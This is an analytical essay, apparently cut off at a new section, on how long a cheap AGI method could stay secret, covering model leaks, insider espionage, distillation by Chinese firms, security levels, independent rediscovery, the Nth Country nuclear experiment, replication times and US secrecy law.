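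Accidents usually reveal less. In 2026 the magazine Fortune learnt that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had built a new model called Mythos. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a security lapse had left details of it in a database that anyone could open. The public learnt that the model existed, but did not get the model or the means to build one. The leak mainly embarrassed Anthropic, because everyone already expected it to be working on something better. If a small group with a cheap AGI made the same mistake, the world would learn that there was a cheap method to find.

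### Insiders and espionage

In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recording device. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), colleagues found the device on about 30 September in a conference room used by executives, where it had been for about two days. Cameras had recorded the engineer near the room on several dates, though he was not authorized to attend meetings there. Prosecutors have yet to prove these allegations.

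A recording device in a meeting room can pick up plans, results and explanations of how something works, but not a terabyte of model weights. The Department of Justice says people in this room often discussed proprietary research and OpenAI's technical progress. Whether or not the charge is true, somebody apparently thought these conversations were worth risking prison to record.

The secret could also leak through a company's internal messages. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how AI companies protect their models, describes a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private details of its technology. Insiders have also taken documents. One was Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a US jury convicted of stealing AI trade secrets.

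The twenty specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that people were the main weakness. They rated approaches through staff as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. The panel was small, and the researchers did not count actual thefts. But the reasoning is hard to fault, because an employee who understands a method is already past all the technical defences around it. Loyal employees can also leak secrets. The researchers regard careless remarks in conversations and conference talks as a major risk that technical controls alone cannot remove.

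Keeping the product secret offers no protection against spies and insiders, who can get the breakthrough out before anything is on sale. Soviet agents got atomic secrets out of the Manhattan Project before the public had heard of the bomb. But a spy must at least suspect that a group has something worth taking. A famous laboratory always attracts that suspicion, while an unknown team might avoid it for as long as it kept quiet.

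The main remedy in the RAND study is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the work so that few people know all of it. If each researcher understood only one part of the training procedure, a single spy would learn only that part. This suits a company with hundreds of researchers, but in a team of five with a five-page method, everyone would probably know the whole method.

Small teams also rely on other people's services. The fourth of the study's five levels rules out AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. A basement team that used one to write its training program would be sending its method, piece by piece, to another company. That company might never look at it, but the team would no longer be the only holder of its secret and might not realise this.

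### Unauthorised use of a restricted model

Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. In April 2026 it limited the model to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could strengthen their defences first. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, reports that a handful of people in a private online chat group also gained access on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. About two weeks later they were still using the model, though apparently not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

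The group reportedly got to use the model but did not get a copy of its weights, although headlines described this as a leak of the model. Anthropic could therefore end the access by closing the route, whereas Meta could not switch off LLaMA on other people's computers. The group also apparently learnt nothing about how Anthropic had trained the model.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, said the breach "was bound to happen" because, with 40 companies involved, thousands of people probably had access. He also argued that if a random chat group could get in, China must have done so already. That is a guess, and the case does not establish it. His point about the number of people with access is much stronger, and it would apply to any group that shared an AGI with selected partners.

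A system that its owners ran on one disconnected machine, only for themselves, would not be exposed in this way, but they would give up most of the money and influence that AGI could bring them. Once they put it to work through suppliers, partners or staff in other places, outsiders would have accounts to misuse.

With present models, outsiders gaining access to a model's behaviour is much less serious than losing the method used to build it. AGI would narrow that gap because it could do AI research itself. Someone who could use it for a few weeks might have it work out how to build another. The RAND researchers already advise companies, from their second security level upwards, to control the use of sensitive methods as training data, since a model may repeat what it has learnt.

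### Distillation

Distillation trains a new model on an existing model's answers, so it doesn't require access to the original weights. The copier can reproduce the original model's behaviour but learns little about how the developer achieved the model's abilities.

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six companies based in China of systematic distillation, which means training their own models on the output of others. Their warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have sent millions of requests to American models and collected billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models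 process. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development and think the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of output from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

Anthropic had earlier made a similar complaint about three Chinese laboratories. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026).

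Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* reports that none of the six companies immediately answered requests for comment. China's embassy in Washington called the accusations a "deliberate attack on China’s development and progress in the AI industry", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said they were unfounded. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce had responded to the accusation against Moonshot by denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but it also argued that distillation was common in both countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides a translation in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

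Independent researchers also had doubts that month. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that some saw no evidence of distillation and that others pointed to technical innovations in the model. The September warning was far more specific, but some of its details are odd. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had used by mid-2025, but those came out in August and September of that year. For Moonshot they list GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away. Large-scale distillation probably took place, since Anthropic and three government agencies all report it, but it is much less certain how much of the Chinese companies' success it explains.

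Distillation did not make those companies cheap to run. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, a figure the agencies call misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that it also leaves out earlier research, and cite analysts who put DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. So far, distillation on this scale has helped large companies catch up with larger ones.

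Distillation needs a steady supply of a system's outputs, so it would not work on a system that nobody outside the group could use. The discoverers of a cheap AGI would therefore have a reason to delay any product, since rivals could start collecting its answers on the day it was released.

### How well companies guard their models

RAND set out five security levels for model weights in a 2024 report. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 kinds of attack. The researchers estimated which attackers could carry out each one. The 2026 study of methods adds a parallel set of levels and raises the count to 44. Each level builds on the ones below it.

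| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What guarding a method adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Very little beyond ordinary computer security |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Sharing research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Formal secrecy labels, monitoring of staff, no personal devices for research |
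| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated networks, soundproof rooms, strict rules on foreign travel |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Vetted staff, no remote work, living quarters on site |

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly level 3 for protecting their weights in 2026. That level should stop most criminals, but not a state that made a serious effort. Anthropic, for instance, says its security standard protects its weights against most attackers, but does not claim that it protects them against the most capable ones.

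The companies' plans for future security are vague. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a comparison of their published policies from 2025, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights against states, and that it did not seem to be on course to do so in time. Google DeepMind's plans stopped at level 4, which it reserved for AI that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI intended to write a stricter standard later. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Companies can therefore slow down to improve security, but level 5 may require years rather than weeks.

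That delay matters most if the breakthrough is sudden. The RAND researchers say that the buildings, staff vetting and separate supply chains for level 5 can take years to arrange, and that companies may need a government's help with some of them. A company that expected to need such protection could begin early, but a small group that developed AGI unexpectedly would have only the security already in place, which might well be level 1.

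Even companies that plan ahead may be protecting the wrong thing. The researchers say an organisation could reasonably choose security level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods if it thought thieves were more interested in the weights. That choice makes sense only while training is very expensive.

Specialists also disagree about whether the strictest measures are worthwhile. Those who had worked in intelligence mostly considered soundproofing and shielded rooms essential against states, while some from ordinary computer security doubted that they were necessary or worth the money. Both sides accepted that such measures would make research slower and less pleasant. These drawbacks would matter especially to a group racing to finish its AGI.

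### Secrets that have held

Companies keep valuable secrets, sometimes for a long time. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, with a technical report that left out the model's size, design and training method. The RAND researchers think that protecting methods is difficult but not hopeless, and that even modest precautions help. They say some techniques give their owners an advantage for only a few weeks, but others may for years.

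The warning about distillation is some evidence that secrecy works. If six well-funded companies did send millions of requests to American models, they presumably had no easier way to get what they wanted. If they had already had the weights, they would have needed the models' answers much less. Apart from LLaMA, none of the cases above is known to have made a leading company's weights or complete training method public. This record is incomplete, because competent spies keep their successes secret.

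The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Suppose each of them has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. Byrnes allows at most two years for the last stretch of research before superintelligence. Over two years, the chance that at least one of five people leaks the secret is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. With 100 people it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If the yearly risk per person were 5 per cent, the chance of a leak among five people would be about 40 per cent.

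Nobody has measured the real risk per person, and it would not stay constant. It might be very low while the group was obscure and its members trusted one another. It would rise if they quarrelled, needed money or hired more staff, and steeply once outsiders suspected what they had. Large companies have more people who know the secret from the start, but they can offer those people high salaries and shares, and threaten them with lawsuits. A small team has less of this leverage and depends more on friendship and shared beliefs.

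A small, disciplined group that told nobody and sold nothing could plausibly keep a cheap method secret for a year or two. During that time it would have to avoid using AGI for anything conspicuous, and so forgo most of the uses that made AGI worth building. Even with good security, another group could find the same method independently.

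## How fast others could rebuild it without stealing it

A second group might find the method without knowing that anyone else had, or it might start looking after hearing that a cheap AGI exists.

### Simultaneous discovery

Scientists and inventors often make the same discovery or invention independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. They argued that once the ingredients of an invention are available and enough capable people are working with them, somebody will make it. Robert Merton, another sociologist, argued in 1961 that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science. He thought rivals would have made many of the discoveries now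 credited to one person if they had not stopped work on hearing that somebody had beaten them.

Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries. Two people or groups made the discovery in 179 cases, three in 51 and more than three in 34. The list leaves out discoveries made only once, but the counts allow a rough estimate of how many there were. If independent discoverers turn up at random, averaging *μ* per idea, there should be *μ*/3 times as many triple discoveries as double ones. The observed ratio is 51/179, so *μ* is about 0.85. There should then be 2/*μ*, or about 2.3, single discoveries for every double one, making about 420. On this estimate, roughly four discoveries in ten had a second discoverer. The true share could be quite different, because some ideas are much easier to find than others.

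The second discovery may also come much later. In about a fifth of Merton's cases, all the discoveries were made within a year of each other, but in about a third they were ten years or more apart. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and hardly anyone noticed. In 1900 two botanists, Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns, reported the same pattern within weeks of each other. Nobody else had been close to finding these laws in Mendel's time, but by 1900 biologists were asking the questions his work answered.

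How quickly others could rebuild a cheap AGI method depends heavily on why it was surprising. If almost nobody was working on anything like it, the discoverers might have years before anyone else found it. But if most AI companies had ignored a field whose researchers published everything, as Byrnes expects, others in that field could be only months behind.

### Knowing that it can be done

Suppose there are 20 plausible lines of research into AGI, only one of them works, and a team needs a year to test each. A team that tried them in random order would take 10.5 years on average. If it knew from the start that the discoverers had used a handful of chips and had a background in neuroscience, it might rule out all but four, and the average would fall to 2.5 years. Four teams that each tested one of the remaining lines would have the answer within a year.

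The news would also make it much easier to raise money. A $20 million search for something worth $1 billion is a bad bet at a 1 per cent chance of success, because the expected return is only $10 million. If the news raised the chance to 10 per cent, the expected return would be $100 million. A team that has failed for two years also normally starts to wonder whether there is anything to find, and a rival's success would remove that doubt.

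General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, testified in 1945 that "the big secret" of the atomic bomb was "that the thing went off", and that the world's scientists had learned more from this than they could have from anything else (quoted in Burr, *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, 2003). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses the term "four minute mile" effect for the same pattern in AI, where knowing that something can be done helps others do it. Roger Bannister first ran a mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy did it 46 days later.

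A recent example is the search for faster ways to multiply large grids of numbers. Over more than 50 years, researchers had lowered the exponent that measures how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the grid to just above 2.37. In early October 2026 OpenAI published a method, found by one of its AI models, that lowered it to 2.25. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, the computer scientist Rafael Pass then published an independent proof. Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) had also appeared by 27 October. Outsiders therefore needed only weeks to rework the result, but they had OpenAI's paper to read. If OpenAI had announced only the number, they would have known what to aim for but might not have found a method yet.

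The owners of a cheap AGI could also mislead their rivals. Rivals who saw it at work would learn that AGI was possible, but not that it was cheap. If they assumed it ran in a huge data centre, they might spend their money building one.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s American officials worried about which country would get nuclear weapons next, and called it the "Nth country". The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed such weapons, decided to find out how well secrecy kept other countries from building them. In May 1964 it asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb using only public information. Robert Selden, a physicist serving in the army, joined them in March 1965.

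None of the three had experience designing weapons. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. Selden could not recall having heard of implosion, the technique used in the Nagasaki bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a runaway chain reaction.

Frank (1967) sets out the rules of the experiment in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*. The bomb had to be powerful enough to matter militarily, and the physicists could assume that a workshop would make any part in any shape and material. They could read anything unclassified. When they wanted an experiment or a large calculation, they described it in writing, and a committee of senior laboratory staff replied with the results. The committee never discussed the work with them in person, so that nobody's reaction could give away an answer.

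A gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, would have been quicker to design. The physicists chose plutonium and implosion instead, partly because implosion bombs had given larger explosions in 1945 and partly because the problem was more interesting. They had a first complete design by December 1965 and expected to finish within a month or two. But as they did the remaining calculations, they realized how much they had not understood, and the work took another year. They completed their report in December 1966, and the laboratory held a hypothetical test of the bomb the following April. They had worked mostly part-time, for a total of three person-years.

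The physicists compared themselves with the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, who had more people, more experience and stronger motivation. But the physicists knew a bomb could be built, and they could draw on 20 years of published research on explosives, shock waves, nuclear physics and reactors.

Popular accounts overstate how certain it is that their bomb would have worked. Dobson recalled that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told them afterwards that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima (National Security Archive, 2025).

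The nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein notes in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) that government censors removed the passages that could confirm this. The uncensored parts of the critique by two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, are unfavourable. Eby and Germain used computer programs that the three didn't have, and their results disagreed with two of the design's main numbers. They thought confidence in the predicted size of the explosion was "unwarranted". Wellerstein guessed that the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most, compared with roughly 15 for the Hiroshima bomb.

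Documents that the National Security Archive later published support the laboratory's version. Frank told officials at secret briefings that the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department notice described the design as workable. The design would probably have produced a nuclear explosion, but neither account gives its size, and nobody outside the government can say how large it would have been.

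The three physicists also had more help than a real Nth country could count on, because people who had built bombs supplied their test results. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done as well, since these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates.

Even a perfect design would not have given anyone a bomb without plutonium. Frank's report estimates that a country would need a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants to make it, with several hundred staff, at about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run in the money of the time. Fissile material is still the main obstacle to building nuclear weapons. A cheap AGI method would have no such obstacle, because its users would already own the computers. Three person-years of work could then produce a working system, rather than just a report like the physicists'.

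Testing would also be easier, because a programmer can try out an idea about AGI by running it. The physicists saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without setting one off.

In another way the physicists had the easier task, because they began with a general idea of how a bomb worked and could look up facts such as how much plutonium sustains a chain reaction. People trying to rebuild a secret AGI method might know only that it existed. It took good physicists three person-years to turn a published outline into a detailed design, and finding the outline could take far longer.

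### Replication times in AI

AI's closest example of rebuilding a system from hints is the response to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. It won an international contest by a wide margin in November 2020, but for more than seven months outsiders had only a rough description of its design. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team used that description to build RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 per cent on the contest's proteins, compared with 90 per cent for AlphaFold 2. Training took four weeks on 64 GPUs. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's full method the same day RoseTTAFold's paper came out.

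AlphaFold 3 came out in May 2024 with a detailed paper but no code. The start-up Chai Discovery released a comparable model, Chai-1, in September, and MIT researchers released another, Boltz-1, with its training code in November.

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, but withheld the details and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of similar ability, 130 days after the announcement. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took about ten times as much. It also reports hearing by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

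| Original | What outsiders had to go on | Outsiders' version | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | A detailed paper | HyperCLOVA, May 2021 | 12 months |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | A rough description | RoseTTAFold, July 2021 | 7 months |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | A detailed paper | Chai-1, September 2024 | 4 months |
| o1, September 2024 | The model's answers and a hint about its training | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

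GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, took the longest to match, although OpenAI had described it in detail. The South Korean company Naver took a year to announce HyperCLOVA, a model of similar size, and Meta took two years to release OPT-175B, a deliberate copy. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022) found that the main obstacles for these and other successors were the cost of compute and a shortage of people who knew how to run such large training jobs. By the time of o1, OpenAI's rivals already had the chips, the engineers and strong language models, so they only had to work out one missing technique. Owners of suitable computers who heard of a cheap AGI method would be in much the same position.

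These delays start from the announcement, so they leave out any time the developers spent using the system in private. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. The followers also worked in the same field as the leaders and had read the same papers. They would have less to build on if the method came from outside that field.

These cases suggest that competent groups could build a working version of a cheap AGI method within weeks or months of reading a full description. If they knew only that it existed and had a few hints, a reasonable guess is six months to two years, provided the method was close to published work. If it depended on an idea that nobody else was near, it could take much longer. AI has no good precedent for that case, but in genetics, Mendel's laws were rediscovered only 34 years after he published them.

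Epoch AI doubts that imitation can make up for a large shortage of compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Even if these two companies understood a new model's methods on the day it came out, they would still need perhaps three months to train their own, and the leaders would use that time to move further ahead. The leaders can also copy from their followers, especially those that publish their work.

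This is a good argument about who stays in front, but a group that reached AGI six months late would still have AGI. And if training took two weeks on cheap hardware, most of the three-month wait would disappear.

### How far behind open models are

Researchers also track how fast others catch up by comparing the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. Epoch AI found that open models were four months behind on average between January and late May 2026. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

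To get this number, Epoch AI combined the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model. For every day in the period, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better, meaning that the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of repeated calculations that allowed for uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

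Open models do less well on hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research on the subject, includes an October 2026 estimate that they were six to seven months behind. The best of them was GLM-5.3, from Z.ai.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for most of 2025. But Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models released in April 2026, had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and it warned that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat them. CAISI, the US government's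 centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

The lag also depends on the day it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from the release of the first public closed model with at least the same score to the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. If a new open model came out every 90 days, always 64 days behind, the lag would climb to 154 days before each release and average 109. Release-day figures therefore make open models look closer to closed ones than they usually are.

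Comparing lags across several years is harder still, because a test that separated good models from bad in 2023 may be too easy for all of them now. *Are Open Models Catching Up* (2026), by the research firm SemiAnalysis, sets each era's best score to 100 and compares models within that era. By this measure, DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out. Epoch AI's average lag for the years around that date was less than half as long.

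Public benchmarks also overstate how capable open models are. In 2026, open models were about four to six months behind closed ones on tests with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is tuning for public tests, as with small models. Some of the difference may arise because people who run private tests often use outside companies to host open models, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. The lag could be longer on real work than on either kind of test, since the big closed companies learn more from paying customers.

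None of these measurements includes unreleased models. Outsiders can catch up with the released models while the leading companies are a generation ahead.

The lag is also a poor measure of how quickly companies could rebuild an AGI from scratch if they had never been able to use it. It shows that several companies can repeat within a year almost anything the leaders release. But Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have large budgets, read everything their rivals publish and, according to the US government, train on their rivals' outputs, which they could not do with a secret AGI. On the other hand, much of the present lag is time spent finding chips and waiting for long training runs, and a cheap method would save that time.

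### Whether the know-how is already widespread

Some people think outsiders would have little to rebuild, because most of the knowledge needed for AGI is already widely known. AI techniques tend to be simple once somebody has found them, and competent engineers everywhere read the same papers. Today's models still have trouble learning on the job and keeping track of very long projects, but there is a fairly short list of likely remedies, including memory that a model can read and write, training on longer tasks, and regularly updating a model's weights with what it has experienced. Experts found many advances of the past few years plausible well before anyone made them work.

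Even someone with no new ideas could in principle imitate evolution by letting simple programs compete in a huge simulated world. The code would be short, and a few more decades of growth in computing might make running it affordable. On this view, those behind the leaders mainly lack money for chips.

Past advances can seem more predictable than they were because people remember the forecasts that came true. Developers with a list of plausible remedies would also still have much work to do to build a working system. According to Epoch AI, AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, even though they can read what others have published. If the know-how were as complete as the argument implies, they could save most of that money.

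The argument is also hard to reconcile with a cheap breakthrough. If the necessary knowledge were widespread and a few gaming cards were enough, somebody would very probably have built AGI by now. So either AGI needs a great deal of compute, and few can afford to rebuild it, or an important idea is missing, and the know-how is not widespread. A sudden, cheap discovery requires that an important idea is missing.

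A great many people could use such an idea once it was public, because they can already turn a technical description into a program, debug it and train a small model. These skills do little to speed up a second discovery, but they would greatly shorten the time between a method's publication and a large number of working copies.

### When AI does the research

AI systems can already do some of the work of rebuilding something from a small public clue. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, and the fix shows an expert roughly where the flaw is. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. This work would otherwise have required a skilled specialist.

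An attack on a browser either works or fails, so the model had a clear test of whether it had finished. A half-built AGI gives less clear feedback, and its builders might not know whether a poor result came from a wrong idea, a mistake in the code or too short a training run. AI help would probably speed up programming and reading before it sped up decisions about which idea to pursue.

The effect on total time depends on how much of the work is waiting. Let *R* be the months of thinking and programming, *s* the factor by which AI speeds these up, and *E* the months spent waiting for training runs:

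*T* = *R*/*s* + *E*

The table takes *R* as nine months and compares a three-month wait for training with a two-week one.

| Wait for training | Without AI help | With research ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 3.9 months |
| 2 weeks | 9.5 months | 1.4 months |

Faster research cuts the total to about a third where training is slow, and to about a seventh where it is quick. AI researchers would therefore speed up replication of a cheap method the most, since less of the work would be waiting for training to finish. The tenfold speed-up is only an illustration, but faster research would clearly shorten replication, so it would probably take less time in 2027 than it did in 2020 or 2024.

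Epoch AI expects research done by AI to widen the gap between leaders and followers, because companies with the most chips can run the most copies of the best models. A group that already had AGI would gain even more, since its AI researchers would be better than anyone else's. But its rivals would need only enough help to reach a level already shown to be possible. Open-weight models that trail the best by less than a year might provide that help, and nobody could cut off the rivals' access to them.

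## Whether a government could keep the method secret

If American officials learned of a cheap AGI method while only its discoverers knew how it worked, they might try to stop anyone from publishing it. Several US laws can keep technical knowledge secret, and some of them bind private citizens, but Congress wrote them with weapons, patents and exports in mind.

### What American law covers

The Confidential, Secret and Top Secret labels are based on a presidential order and apply only to information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. Officials could classify a method developed under a defence contract, but not the notes of five people who had paid for their own computers, unless those people agreed to work for the government.

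The Atomic Energy Act goes much further, making data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons secret from the moment of creation, whoever creates it. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, explain that this "born secret" rule would bind even a student who worked out a design unaided. Officials have seldom used it against private work. The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks government secrecy, once thought the only case was a private process for enriching uranium, but later learnt of at least one more.

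A training method contains no nuclear data, so the rule does not cover it, though it might cover some finished models. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model's weights could be born secret if the public could retrieve bomb designs from them. An AGI as able as John von Neumann, the standard Byrnes uses, would raise this problem at once, because von Neumann helped design the implosion system of the Nagasaki bomb. But the rule would cover only the model, so the discoverers could still publish five pages on how to train one.

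The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors to reveal what they have put in a patent application. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) counted 5,784 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2017. Of the 132 new ones, 39 bound private inventors whose work the government had no property interest in. The Federation of American Scientists (2007) called these private orders a constitutional anomaly, but reported that nobody had successfully challenged them in court. An inventor can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent. The discoverers of a cheap AGI would have little reason to apply, since doing so would reveal the method to officials.

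US export controls require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, and sharing such knowledge with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The Commerce Department can add new technology to the list quickly, as it did in January 2020 with AI software for analysing satellite images. In January 2025 it added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, though it announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The rule would not have covered an AGI trained with 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the estimate based on 20 years of human learning, because that is about 170 times below the threshold. Export rules also generally exclude anything already published, so officials could stop a company from selling the method to a foreign buyer but could do little to control it once somebody had posted it on the open internet.

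| Legal tool | What it covers | Could it reach a private AGI method today? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification by presidential order | Information the government owns, produces or controls | Only if the discoverers work for the government |
| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear data, whoever creates it | No, though it might reach a model that can reveal bomb designs |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Inventions in patent applications | Only if the discoverers apply for a patent |
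| Export controls | Listed technology sent abroad or shared with foreigners | Yes, if officials list it before anyone publishes it |

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that no agency now has the power to classify AI research, and that the courts would want clear authorisation from Congress for anything so important. Congress could pass a law granting this power, and Mark and Scher suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a model.

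Even with a new law, making detailed rules is ordinarily slow. The White House budget office can take 90 days to review a draft, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a final review can take another 90. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. Agencies can skip some of these steps for military matters and emergencies, and Mark and Scher urge Congress to exempt AI rules from most of them. A public consultation prompted by one discovery would also reveal that there was something to look for.

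### Free speech and prior restraint

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, would give the discoverers a further defence. Mark and Scher think it probably covers training algorithms but not weights. Engineers write algorithms for one another to read and teach them in universities, whereas a file of weights is closer to instructions for a machine. Mark and Scher rely partly on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who in the 1990s wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence. Two courts accepted that source code, which people write and read, could be protected speech, but the case set no binding precedent.

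This division helps a government control today's AI, because few people can afford to train a frontier model from a published description. A cheap AGI would be harder to control this way, because the method is the part the Constitution probably protects.

American judges are especially reluctant to forbid publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the standard that Mark and Scher draw from that case, the government must show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, and they doubt that predictions about AI would be enough without hard evidence. Officials might have that evidence if they could show a judge a working AGI, but their case would be much weaker if they had only a rumour about five people and a few gaming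 cards.

An American court order would not bind researchers in another country, so a team in Toronto or Beijing that found the same method could still publish it.

### The hydrogen bomb article

A court has directly considered the born-secret rule only once, and the case shows how hard such an order is to maintain. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said all his information came from unclassified sources. The government replied that he had combined ideas that nobody had previously disclosed together.

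Judge Robert Warren blocked publication on 9 March with an order that he said would last for the shortest time possible (Warren, 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*), but he extended it later that month. He accepted that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would damage a cherished right, but thought that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all" (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*).

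The order made other people want to find the secret and print it. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator, pointing out where the information had already appeared. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers published it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then explained the secret in a letter to another senator. A local paper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed it in September. The Justice Department dropped the case a day later, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. *The Progressive* ran the article in November.

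The government had therefore delayed one magazine by about eight months and failed to keep the information secret. By going to court, it had also publicly confirmed that Morland was broadly right, when he might otherwise have seemed like one more amateur with a theory. A lawsuit over a cheap AGI method would also confirm that the method worked, and anyone with a copy could post it online before a judge had read the court filings.

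The article did no obvious harm, mainly because an explanation alone isn't enough to build a hydrogen bomb. Building one also requires an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off and a large industry to make the materials.

### What secrecy did for the atomic bomb

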